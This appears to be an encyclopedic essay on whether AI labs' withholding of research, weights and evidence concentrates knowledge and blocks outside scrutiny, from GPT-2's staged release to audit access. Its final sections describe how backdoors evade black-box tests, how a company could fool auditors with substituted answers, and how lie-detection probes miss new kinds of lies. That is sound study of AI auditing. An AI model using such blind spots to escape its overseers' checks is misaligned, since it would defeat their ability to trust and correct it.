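# The objection that publication restraint lets large AI labs gatekeep knowledge and avoid scrutiny

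## What do AI labs withhold, and how did the dispute begin?

In artificial intelligence, publication restraint means withholding or delaying all or part of a research result or model because releasing it could help someone do harm. It is based on the idea of an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, such as a working method of attack. Biologists and nuclear scientists argued over such hazards long before computer scientists did. In AI the argument is mostly about frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train some of the most capable models. Critics, many of them academics and independent researchers, object that restraint lets a few rich companies keep knowledge to themselves, avoid outside checks and decide alone what counts as dangerous. Defenders answer that some of this knowledge would help criminals or hostile states,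 and that nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

### What a lab can keep back

People argue most over whether labs should release a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer has no practical control over what they do with it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A lab can also withhold its training method or data. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, roughly describes a trained model as code plus data plus computing power. An outsider who has the code and data can therefore rebuild a model whose weights the lab never released, if someone pays for the computing power.

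Sometimes a finding is sensitive in itself, for example that a certain kind of attack works. Even announcing it gives something away, because the hard part of technology, as Jeremy Howard (2019) observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all. A lab can also withhold the evidence behind a safety claim. It may report in a system card (a developer's document describing a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards) that a model did well on a test, but leave out the questions or raw results. And it can restrict use of the model, either by running it on its own computers and letting customers send text and receive replies, or by choosing who may use it at all, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

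Labs withhold this material for several reasons besides fear of misuse. Publishing a method helps rival developers, which a lab may want to avoid because it would lose sales or because it thinks the rivals are careless. Code and data can be trade secrets. Release also costs money, since someone has to tidy the code, document it and deal with complaints. Strictly speaking, only withholding for fear of harm is publication restraint. But a lab can have several reasons for one decision. In 2023, for example, OpenAI cited both competition and safety for leaving out the details of GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell the motive from the omission alone.

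### The GPT-2 announcement

The current dispute began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI published the blog post *Better language models and their implications*, which presented a language model named GPT-2. The San Francisco lab was then moving away from its origins as a non-profit. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page. The best-known sample is a news report about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI said that it had picked its samples by hand, and that on familiar subjects the model produced something reasonable about half the time.

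OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a small version of the model with 117 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the full size. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions, but explained that it had built the dataset by following links that Reddit users had rated well. Outsiders therefore had the finding and most of the method, but not the full-size model.

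The post listed four possible malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to talk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

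Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, including some OpenAI staff under pseudonyms. Their accounts suggest that worry and strategy both played a larger part in the decision than the post indicates. Staff had played with the model throughout its training. Outsiders who saw samples told one senior employee not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The same employee remembered sitting in an airport, generating fake news about Brexit, and being alarmed at how good the model had become. The employee also called the decision partly symbolic, reasoning that progress would speed up and that a field that had never practised holding anything back would be unready when it had to. OpenAI also wanted to be the first to set the terms of discussion, and in January 2019 Google researchers had already mentioned realistic long articles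 as an exciting use of a related design.

This caused a row because AI researchers routinely put their code and trained models online with their papers, so that others could check and extend the work. A trained model, as Shevlane points out, is the best available description of itself, and it is also a machine that a stranger can use. People who think of it as knowledge find withholding it close to a betrayal of science, while those who think of it as machinery find it odd that anyone would release it by default. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that no major research organisation was previously known to have given safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret.

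### The case against withholding

Much of the early reaction was about publicity. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before outside scientists could, and the headlines were sensational. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, and others called the affair a fear-mongering stunt.

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia and taught at Caltech, raised a more substantial objection on a panel that VentureBeat covered. She said that withholding would hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious actors, who could work from the paper and the blog post. That argument applies even if the model was dangerous, but she also told Axios that the field was "still very far away from the risks", which would make withholding unnecessary. Sam Bowman,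 a professor at New York University, made a similar point to Axios, describing a compromise that slowed researchers down without any lasting gain in safety.

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy suits destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but not deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He reasoned that society has to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them does not protect anyone from the blast, whereas people who know about doctored photographs stop believing everything they see. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures when few people knew that pictures could be altered, but Photoshop has done comparatively little damage even though high school students can use it. Zhang considered GPT-2 a deceptive technology, so he wanted its power to be as widely known as possible.

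Zhang also doubted that the evidence OpenAI had shown proved the model dangerous. In the sample text, the unicorns had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second, and a prompt about talking unicorns makes nonsense harder to notice. OpenAI had not compared the model directly with openly available models such as Google's BERT. Zhang argued that extraordinary claims need checking. People would believe OpenAI this time because of its earlier open work, but other labs might lie, and nobody could tell without the code. He worried that, in the long run, researchers elsewhere would copy the policy and the field would become closed. As a compromise, he suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date.

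The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model, but left open whether withholding it was right. EFF complained that OpenAI had listed possible harms without rigorously assessing them, and had then denied researchers the means to do so. EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. With fake text there is no maker to tell or repair to wait for, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF argued that because AI research already needed so much computing power and data, the habit of openness was one of the few pressures on private labs to share anything, and that OpenAI was weakening it. EFF doubted that any single organisation could assess the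 ethics of its own work objectively.

### The case for it

Howard, a founder of the AI company fast.ai, came closest to a middle position. He estimated that training a copy of OpenAI's model in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, rented for roughly $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and do it for about $20,000. He therefore expected withholding the model to delay copies by at least a couple of months, which he thought worthwhile. Security researchers give warning before they publish a flaw, and he did not want AI researchers to adopt the opposite custom. But he most feared governments running disinformation campaigns, and a cost of $100,000 would not stop them, though it would stop small organisations, some of which might have built defences. His essay concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI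 should release the model. A few days later he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it badly.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that the Photoshop comparison fails because people communicate mostly in words and use pictures as support. His main fear was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Astroturfers could already pay people to write many varied comments slowly, or use a template to produce far more quickly, but the template gave them away. A model like GPT-2 could produce comments that were both plentiful and varied. Short comments do not need to stay coherent over a page, so the wandering of GPT-2's unicorn story was not reassuring. Zelikman considered how the public might adapt. People could give up anonymity online, trust only a tight circle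 of acquaintances, or write at such length that machines could not keep up, but he disliked all of these options. This is the strongest reply to Zhang, because being sceptical of every stranger's comment has drawbacks that being sceptical of photographs does not.

Zelikman expected someone to put a copy of the model online within a few months. He still thought the delay was useful because it gave lawmakers a chance to act and let the field practice on a low-stakes case. He was also willing to let vetted non-profit institutions have the model under contract.

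Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, addressed the charge of publicity-seeking in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. He asked how anyone could know that the lab was not after money and influence, and answered that nobody could. He believed in its good intentions because he knew many of the people there, which is a fair reason but one that outsiders don't share. He sensibly concluded that the field needed open standards for release.

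### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI named its policy "staged release", which meant putting out larger and larger versions of the model and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 345 million parameters and offered the two larger ones to selected partners. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August, and the full model on 5 November.

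By August OpenAI had named only four partner research groups, which were studying how readily people believe machine-written text, how extremists might use the model, its biases, and ways of detecting its output. OpenAI approved each project, and the partners worked under a licence that barred other uses. Everyone else had to wait, and Shevlane found that many researchers resented this because they saw the model's dangers as a scientific question that they were the right people to answer. An OpenAI employee countered that AI researchers knew little about how propaganda topples governments, and that the lab was consulting people who did. One Berkeley student who favoured open release conceded that it is a good way to learn whether a model can be misused, but that by then it is too late.

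Meanwhile, others were building similar models. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model made specifically to write fake news, along with a detector for it. The team had asked OpenAI for access, but OpenAI's offer was too restricted for the research they wanted to do. They published their training code and withheld their largest model from the public, but sent it to researchers who asked by email. To vet these researchers, the lead author, Rowan Zellers, mostly searched for their names on Google.

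In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, said he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using some $43,000 worth of computing power that Google had given him free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, talked to him about Russian disinformation but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, then told him that GPT-2 hardly mattered compared with whether a lab could choose to go slowly without others forcing it to speed up, because one day the model might be truly dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and did not release his model, which turned out to be much weaker than the original.

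Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, ended the wait for a full-size model on 22 August by putting their own online. They too had wanted to study GPT-2 and had not got access. Their model performed slightly worse than OpenAI's largest and better than its second largest. Google had again supplied the computers. The project used $500,000 worth of computing, most of which they said was wasted, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. He told Shevlane that Google also had a commercial motive, because people who later used code written for its chips would become paying customers. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model of its own.

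Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, two young AI firms, also held back models, matching OpenAI's release schedule, though AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published its code but not its weights. Shevlane concludes that staged release was a partial success, delaying a downloadable equivalent of the full GPT-2 by four to seven months.

### Which predictions came true

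Nearly everyone, including OpenAI, had predicted that others would replicate the model, so the replication settled less of the dispute than the critics supposed. The two sides disagreed about whether a delay of some months was worth its drawbacks, which depends on how much harm the model would have done in the meantime.

The limited record on harm favours the sceptics. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for either. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. One group trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and another found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. However, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see everything, and a full-sized model had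 been available for only about eleven weeks. The lack of strong evidence after nine months could mean either that the model was harmless or that the delay had worked.

Anandkumar was half right about resources. Students did replicate the model, which suggests that the barrier was low, but they used computers that Google chose to lend them. Researchers without such a sponsor had to wait. She was also right that restriction would not stop replication. It even helped cause it, since the Grover team and the Brown students both built their own models partly because they could not study OpenAI's.

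Howard's fear that withholding would leave the public with fewer defences is harder to judge. The Grover team built its detector without GPT-2's weights, but had to train its own model first. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the lab considered too low for use on its own. In August it had said a working system would need to be accurate 99.9% of the time or more. Nobody tested Zhang's hope that awareness would protect people. In one partner study, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected GPT-2's better articles.

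Zhang and EFF were right that other labs would follow. Google and Microsoft both withheld language models in early 2020, and later that year OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers. It is unclear how much the decision to withhold GPT-2 influenced these later ones. GPT-3 was also OpenAI's first commercial product, so the company had a financial reason to withhold it, regardless of safety.

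That model took over 100 times as much computing power to train, and Shevlane found that copies came much more slowly. In 2019 a determined student could copy GPT-2 within months and so override the lab's decision to withhold it. The biggest limitation of the GPT-2 case is that it cannot show what happens when only a few companies can afford to copy a withheld model. It also cannot show what happens when a model is so dangerous that one early copy would be a disaster.

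### The objection as three claims

The critics of 2019 ran together several complaints that can be true or false independently.

The claim about concentration is that withholding leaves knowledge in the hands of a few large companies. This is true only if a company keeps using something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere, and if the withholding is what excludes them. If a university could not afford to train or run the model even with every detail, the cause is the price of computing, and publication would help only a little.

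A different objection is that outsiders can no longer check what companies say. This holds only if a claim of public importance, such as that a model is dangerous or that its safeguards work, depends on the withheld material and an independent person could not test it without publication. The objection is separate from the one about concentration because a lab can let a few outsiders examine a model, as OpenAI did with its partners, and still keep the model's benefits to itself. Such checking can fall short if auditors seem to risk losing access by sharing unflattering results, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access.

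The last claim is that companies judge the hazards of their own work. This is a real objection only if the company has the final say and a stake in the answer, and if another available judge would probably do better. The objection also applies to decisions to release. Before publishing its model, Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, and described this as bringing in a broad set of values. Shevlane found that the staff had supplied a list of questions but made no recommendation, and that Salesforce treated its answers as confidential. A company can also block publication for reasons other than safety. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards. Many onlookers suspected that the company wanted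 to suppress the criticism, and Gebru left Google during the dispute.

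## Does withholding concentrate knowledge in large companies?

Two graduate students could undo OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 because copying the model was fairly cheap. Whether withholding concentrates knowledge today depends on how much the cost of copying has risen, and on whether that cost or the secrecy stops outsiders from copying models.

### How a withheld result stays inside

Suppose a lab discovers a better way to train models to work through long problems, and keeps it secret. Its engineers use the method in their next model and start improving on it. Outsiders can see that the new model is better, but they have to work out why. Testing a guess properly means training a model, which takes computing power, data and people who know how to keep a large training run from failing. A university department without these may never try. A rival company with all three may find the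 method, or an equivalent, within months, but by then the first lab will have improved on it.

Developing frontier AI models has quickly become more expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a rate of about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which compounds to more than 500-fold over five years. Both project that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes independent replication unaffordable.

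Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the two largest costs of developing GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Energy was only 2–6% of the total. The cost of staff matters here because much of what engineers know is tacit. They learned it from runs that went wrong and would struggle to write it all down. A paper passes on only part of this knowledge. A rival company can get more of it by hiring the engineers, but few universities can afford to.

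However, these are prices for the newest and largest models, and an outsider doesn't always have to match them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on the field, gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers selected and cleaned their data carefully. These benchmarks don't measure everything a model can do, but the example suggests that good data work can replace some of the computing power.

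### Who makes the models and who writes the papers

Companies and universities did roughly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s. In a 2023 article in Science, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies were by then building 96% of the largest models in any given year, and that their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Eastwood summarised the article for the MIT Sloan School of Management in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*.

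Newer counts are similar. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87, universities made one, and the two made five together. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Researchers pick this list by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, so it covers prominent models rather than all models.

Universities still produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 11.5%. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, even as their share of notable models kept growing. We would expect this pattern if companies had stopped publishing their best work, but it is weak evidence because citations take years to accumulate and the 2024 list may still change.

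Training code is a more direct sign. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and open-sourced it for four.

Recent figures on where AI PhDs take jobs favor industry less than they used to. *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 article, reports that 40.9% of new American AI PhDs went to industry in 2011 and 41.6% to academia. By 2022 the shares were 70.7% and 20.0%. But a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia. If that lasts, universities will employ a larger share of AI researchers, but this won't give them more chips.

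### What published papers can show

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what companies and universities publish. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety" and "bias" and had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

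Many papers had authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit by author. A company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI of all kinds and the companies had 1,527. But the companies' papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper, while the universities' had 78,858, an average of 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

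These numbers show that other researchers rely heavily on what a few companies choose to publish. They don't measure how much the companies withhold, because the sample includes only published papers. If anything, they are evidence against the simplest version of the objection, since companies that withheld all their safety research would not be the most cited authors in the field. They also suggest that outsiders would lose a lot if the companies stopped publishing.

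Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a press report that the company may be publishing less on purpose, for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so the fall does not by itself prove secrecy. The sample also leaves out system cards and papers that appear only on Meta's website, and it seems to miss an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations.

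### What secrecy adds to the price

Even if every lab published everything, most universities still could not train a frontier model. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research* attributes the companies' advantage to data, computing power and skilled people, and publication would supply only some of the data. Thompson told MIT Sloan that AI also lacks the division of labour found in drug research, where universities can identify a promising target at reasonable cost and companies pay for the clinical trials. Anyone who wants to add to a model like ChatGPT has to build on the whole model.

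Computing power is short even at rich universities. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024), Daniel Zhang of Stanford's AI institute said that researchers there often complain of having too little of it for their doctoral theses. If the price of computing is the main problem, the obvious remedy is public money for computers. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, went to Washington to ask for that money. He warned that without it, a narrow group would end up with "a bunch of insights that are hard to publish".

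Secrecy still matters, but how much depends on what a lab withholds. Reading about a published method costs almost nothing. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI could pay for computing, but without that paper it would have had to find the transformer or an equally good design itself. Josh Albrecht, an executive at the AI startup Imbue, told Albergotti that most of the largest AI companies were building on work from Google or universities.

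A company may also withhold an idea that it doesn't use but others would. Albergotti's example is RISC, a simplified design for computer processors. IBM conceived it in 1975 and set it aside because it served no business purpose. Berkeley researchers heard of it five years later and developed it with government money, and processors of this type now run nearly every smartphone.

Secrecy matters even more for model weights, because withholding them is the main obstacle for outsiders who want to study a model. Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who downloads the weights avoids that expense. A university would still need expensive hardware to run a large model, but studying a finished model costs far less than making one.

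No amount of computing power will reproduce the records of how people use a model. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies can see how their products respond to millions of users and where those products fail. Outside researchers have to rely on incidents that reach the press and a few old or partial collections of chats.

So the critics are right that secrecy excludes people whom price alone would not. But little of this secrecy is publication restraint in the strict sense, which is withholding information for fear of harm. Strauss and colleagues attribute the secrecy about usage records to fear of lawsuits and competition. Anthropic's stated position in 2024 was that it would publish all its safety research and withhold findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. None of the counts above separates withholding for safety from withholding for profit. If labs stopped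 withholding information for fear of harm, much of the concentration would probably remain.

### Would openness spread power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in their 2023 paper *Open (for Business)* that openness alone does not change who holds power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, they write that AI systems rely on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". People have nevertheless transferred to AI the hopes they once had for open-source software.

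The comparison with open-source software doesn't hold for production, because large models need much more computing power. A volunteer with a laptop can change an ordinary open-source program and run the new version, but one who downloads a large model has to rent chips to run it and can't afford to train its successor. Openness can also bring business to the companies that own the computing power, which may be partly why Google lent computers to the students who copied GPT-2.

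The best evidence against this view is how closely open-weight models follow the leaders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Secrecy and high costs evidently did not stop other companies from rediscovering most of what the leaders knew.

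*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train their models on the questions. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

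A lag of a few months can also mean a sizeable difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, judging by the length of the tasks they can complete. For closed models, that length has been doubling every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lead is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). If the doubling time were half as long, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. But Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

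All these comparisons use publicly available models, but Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI companies use internal systems more capable than anything they have released. The delay before release adds to the lag. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model four months behind the public version is seven months behind the company. Meanwhile, the company can use the internal model to help build the next one. Customers may not get the same help even after release. Anthropic, for example, limits the use of Claude Fable 5 for AI research.

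Releasing open weights also spreads models more widely than the knowledge of how to make them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Most of the leading open models come from well-funded companies, including Alibaba and Amazon. Rediscovery has increased the number of companies that can build such models, but it has not made building them possible for universities.

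Even so, Widder, Whittaker and West's argument can make openness sound less useful than it is. Bengio and colleagues credit open-weight models with significant research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. These groups do not threaten the position of OpenAI or Google, but they gain a kind of power because they can do things that they could not do with a rented model.

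Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, advise universities to stop competing with corporate labs at the frontier. They want universities to judge the quality of research, track where knowledge comes from and whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This plan accepts that companies will make the models, and it needs less computing power than competing would. But Chesterman and Loy also say that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce proprietary systems. Universities can't easily act as a counterweight to systems they can't examine, so the plan needs more openness than they now get.

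### When concentration is the purpose

Defenders of restraint can accept much of this and still argue that a few people should hold some knowledge for a while. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall open weights, and that their safeguards are easier to remove and their misuse harder to trace. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti quotes, worries most about sophisticated attackers who would download a model, disable its safety features and build their own version.

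If a model that is good at finding flaws in widely used software is released to everyone on the same day, attackers can exploit a flaw before anyone has repaired it. Giving the model to the software's maintainers some months earlier deliberately concentrates access, so that they can repair many of the flaws first.

The lag of open-weight models shows roughly how long such a head start lasts. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That is longer than the general lag, and it gives defenders time to do useful work if they have the withheld model. If the developer keeps the model to itself, no one outside the company becomes better protected during those months.

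The argument also works only if somebody can build a defence in time. It suits software flaws, which maintainers can repair, but it suited fake text badly in 2019 because, as EFF complained, there was no repair to wait for. If no defence is possible, a lab has to argue for withholding the knowledge indefinitely, which is harder to justify and, with rivals a few months behind, harder to do alone.

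Even a good reason for withholding a model eventually stops applying. Once the repairs are in place, there is little left to protect. Once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, attackers have what they need, and continued withholding mostly excludes the researchers and defenders who would have used the withheld model.

It is less clear whether the argument ever covers a method that only makes training cheaper. A defender could say that publishing such a method would help careless companies and hostile states build dangerous models sooner. That may be true, but the same reasoning would apply for as long as the lab stayed ahead, and it would justify keeping almost any trade secret.

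## Which claims can outsiders not check?

How much a company must reveal before outsiders can check a claim depends on the claim. Anyone who can query a model can try to reproduce its score on a public test, but querying it can't show whether spies used it last autumn.

### What different kinds of access allow

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the answer), and train the model further (fine-tuning). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word. "Outside-the-box"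 access covers material about the model, including training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing misses too much. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They can't study the model separately from any filter the company has placed around it. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, an auditor can use the gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally display.

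Outsiders cannot check every claim about an open-weight model, even though they can download it. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether the model saw the test questions during training also needs the training data.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, see more merit in black-box access, which they call the minimum for an informative audit. It works for any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice, provided the company gives auditors the same system it gives everyone else.

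Applied to the claims that labs make, these distinctions come out roughly as follows.

| What the company claims | What an outsider needs to check it | What can go wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| The model got a certain score on a benchmark | Black-box access to the same version, the questions and the scoring method; training data, to rule out that the model had seen the answers | The outsider tests a different version, or mistakes memory for skill |
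| The model can do something dangerous | One success that an expert can confirm, or black-box access with the safeguards off | The outsider has to trust examples that the company picked |
| The model cannot do it | White-box access, including fine-tuning | Failures may only mean that the testers asked badly |
| A safeguard works | Very many black-box trials, white-box access to search for weak points, and logs of real use | Tests miss rare failures and skilled attackers |
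| An incident happened as described | Internal logs, and records from the victims | The outsider has almost nothing to examine |

A dangerous ability is much easier to confirm than to rule out. One working demonstration proves that a model has the ability, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers lacked skill. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a company's word, because reassuring claims, such as that a model can't do something or that a safeguard holds, require the most access to check.

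### How much does deeper access add?

Companies resist white-box access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what auditors gain from that access and whether more queries or computing power could substitute for it.

They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do an auditor's job. They varied the probe's depth of access to the audited model, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

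The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average, using 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers the team had built. For the larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so someone who collects enough outputs can estimate it.

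For the second job, the team simulated a company that cheats its auditor. When the auditor asks for the model's answer to one input, the company returns the answer to a similar input instead. The team measured how often the probe would rate a random faked response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised this figure by 0.08 on average, and access to the layers inside the model raised it by roughly another 0.11 in total.

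The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe given only the text and word probabilities scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Adding a single internal layer raised the score to 0.98, and a probe with that layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. Deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models. Probes with full access scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new types, and on one new type they did no better than guessing for two of the models.

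These results support Casper and colleagues on some claims and weaken their case on others. An outsider with an ordinary account and a decent budget can check a claim about average behaviour fairly well. But in the simulation, no number of yes-or-no answers could reveal whether the company was serving honest answers. The lie-detection results are also a reason not to treat white-box access as a guarantee, since an auditor could look inside a model, find no lies of the familiar kind and miss the others.

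The experiments have limits. The classifiers in the first two jobs took only five numbers as input, and the lie-detection probes were trained mostly on models that researchers had instructed to lie. The team did not test access to weights or training data. A better probe might do more with the same access, so the scores are a lower bound on what is achievable.

### The price of ruling out a rare failure

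Safeguards raise a further problem, because a clean test record can't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

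After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, and the tester needs about 470,000 trials to reach the same assurance.

At a rate of one in 100,000, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce a hundred such failures daily, which the company could find in its logs. A researcher whose account allows 1,000 questions a day would need 300 days to complete the trials. By then the company may have replaced the model, in which case the researcher would have to start again.

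Cost limits what outsiders can check through paid access. At one cent per question, 300,000 questions cost $3,000, which a university could afford. Tests of what a model can do as an agent, working alone for hours, cost far more. When Anthropic searched one operating system for flaws, a thousand runs cost just under $20,000, or about $20 each. At that price, 300,000 runs would cost about $6 million.

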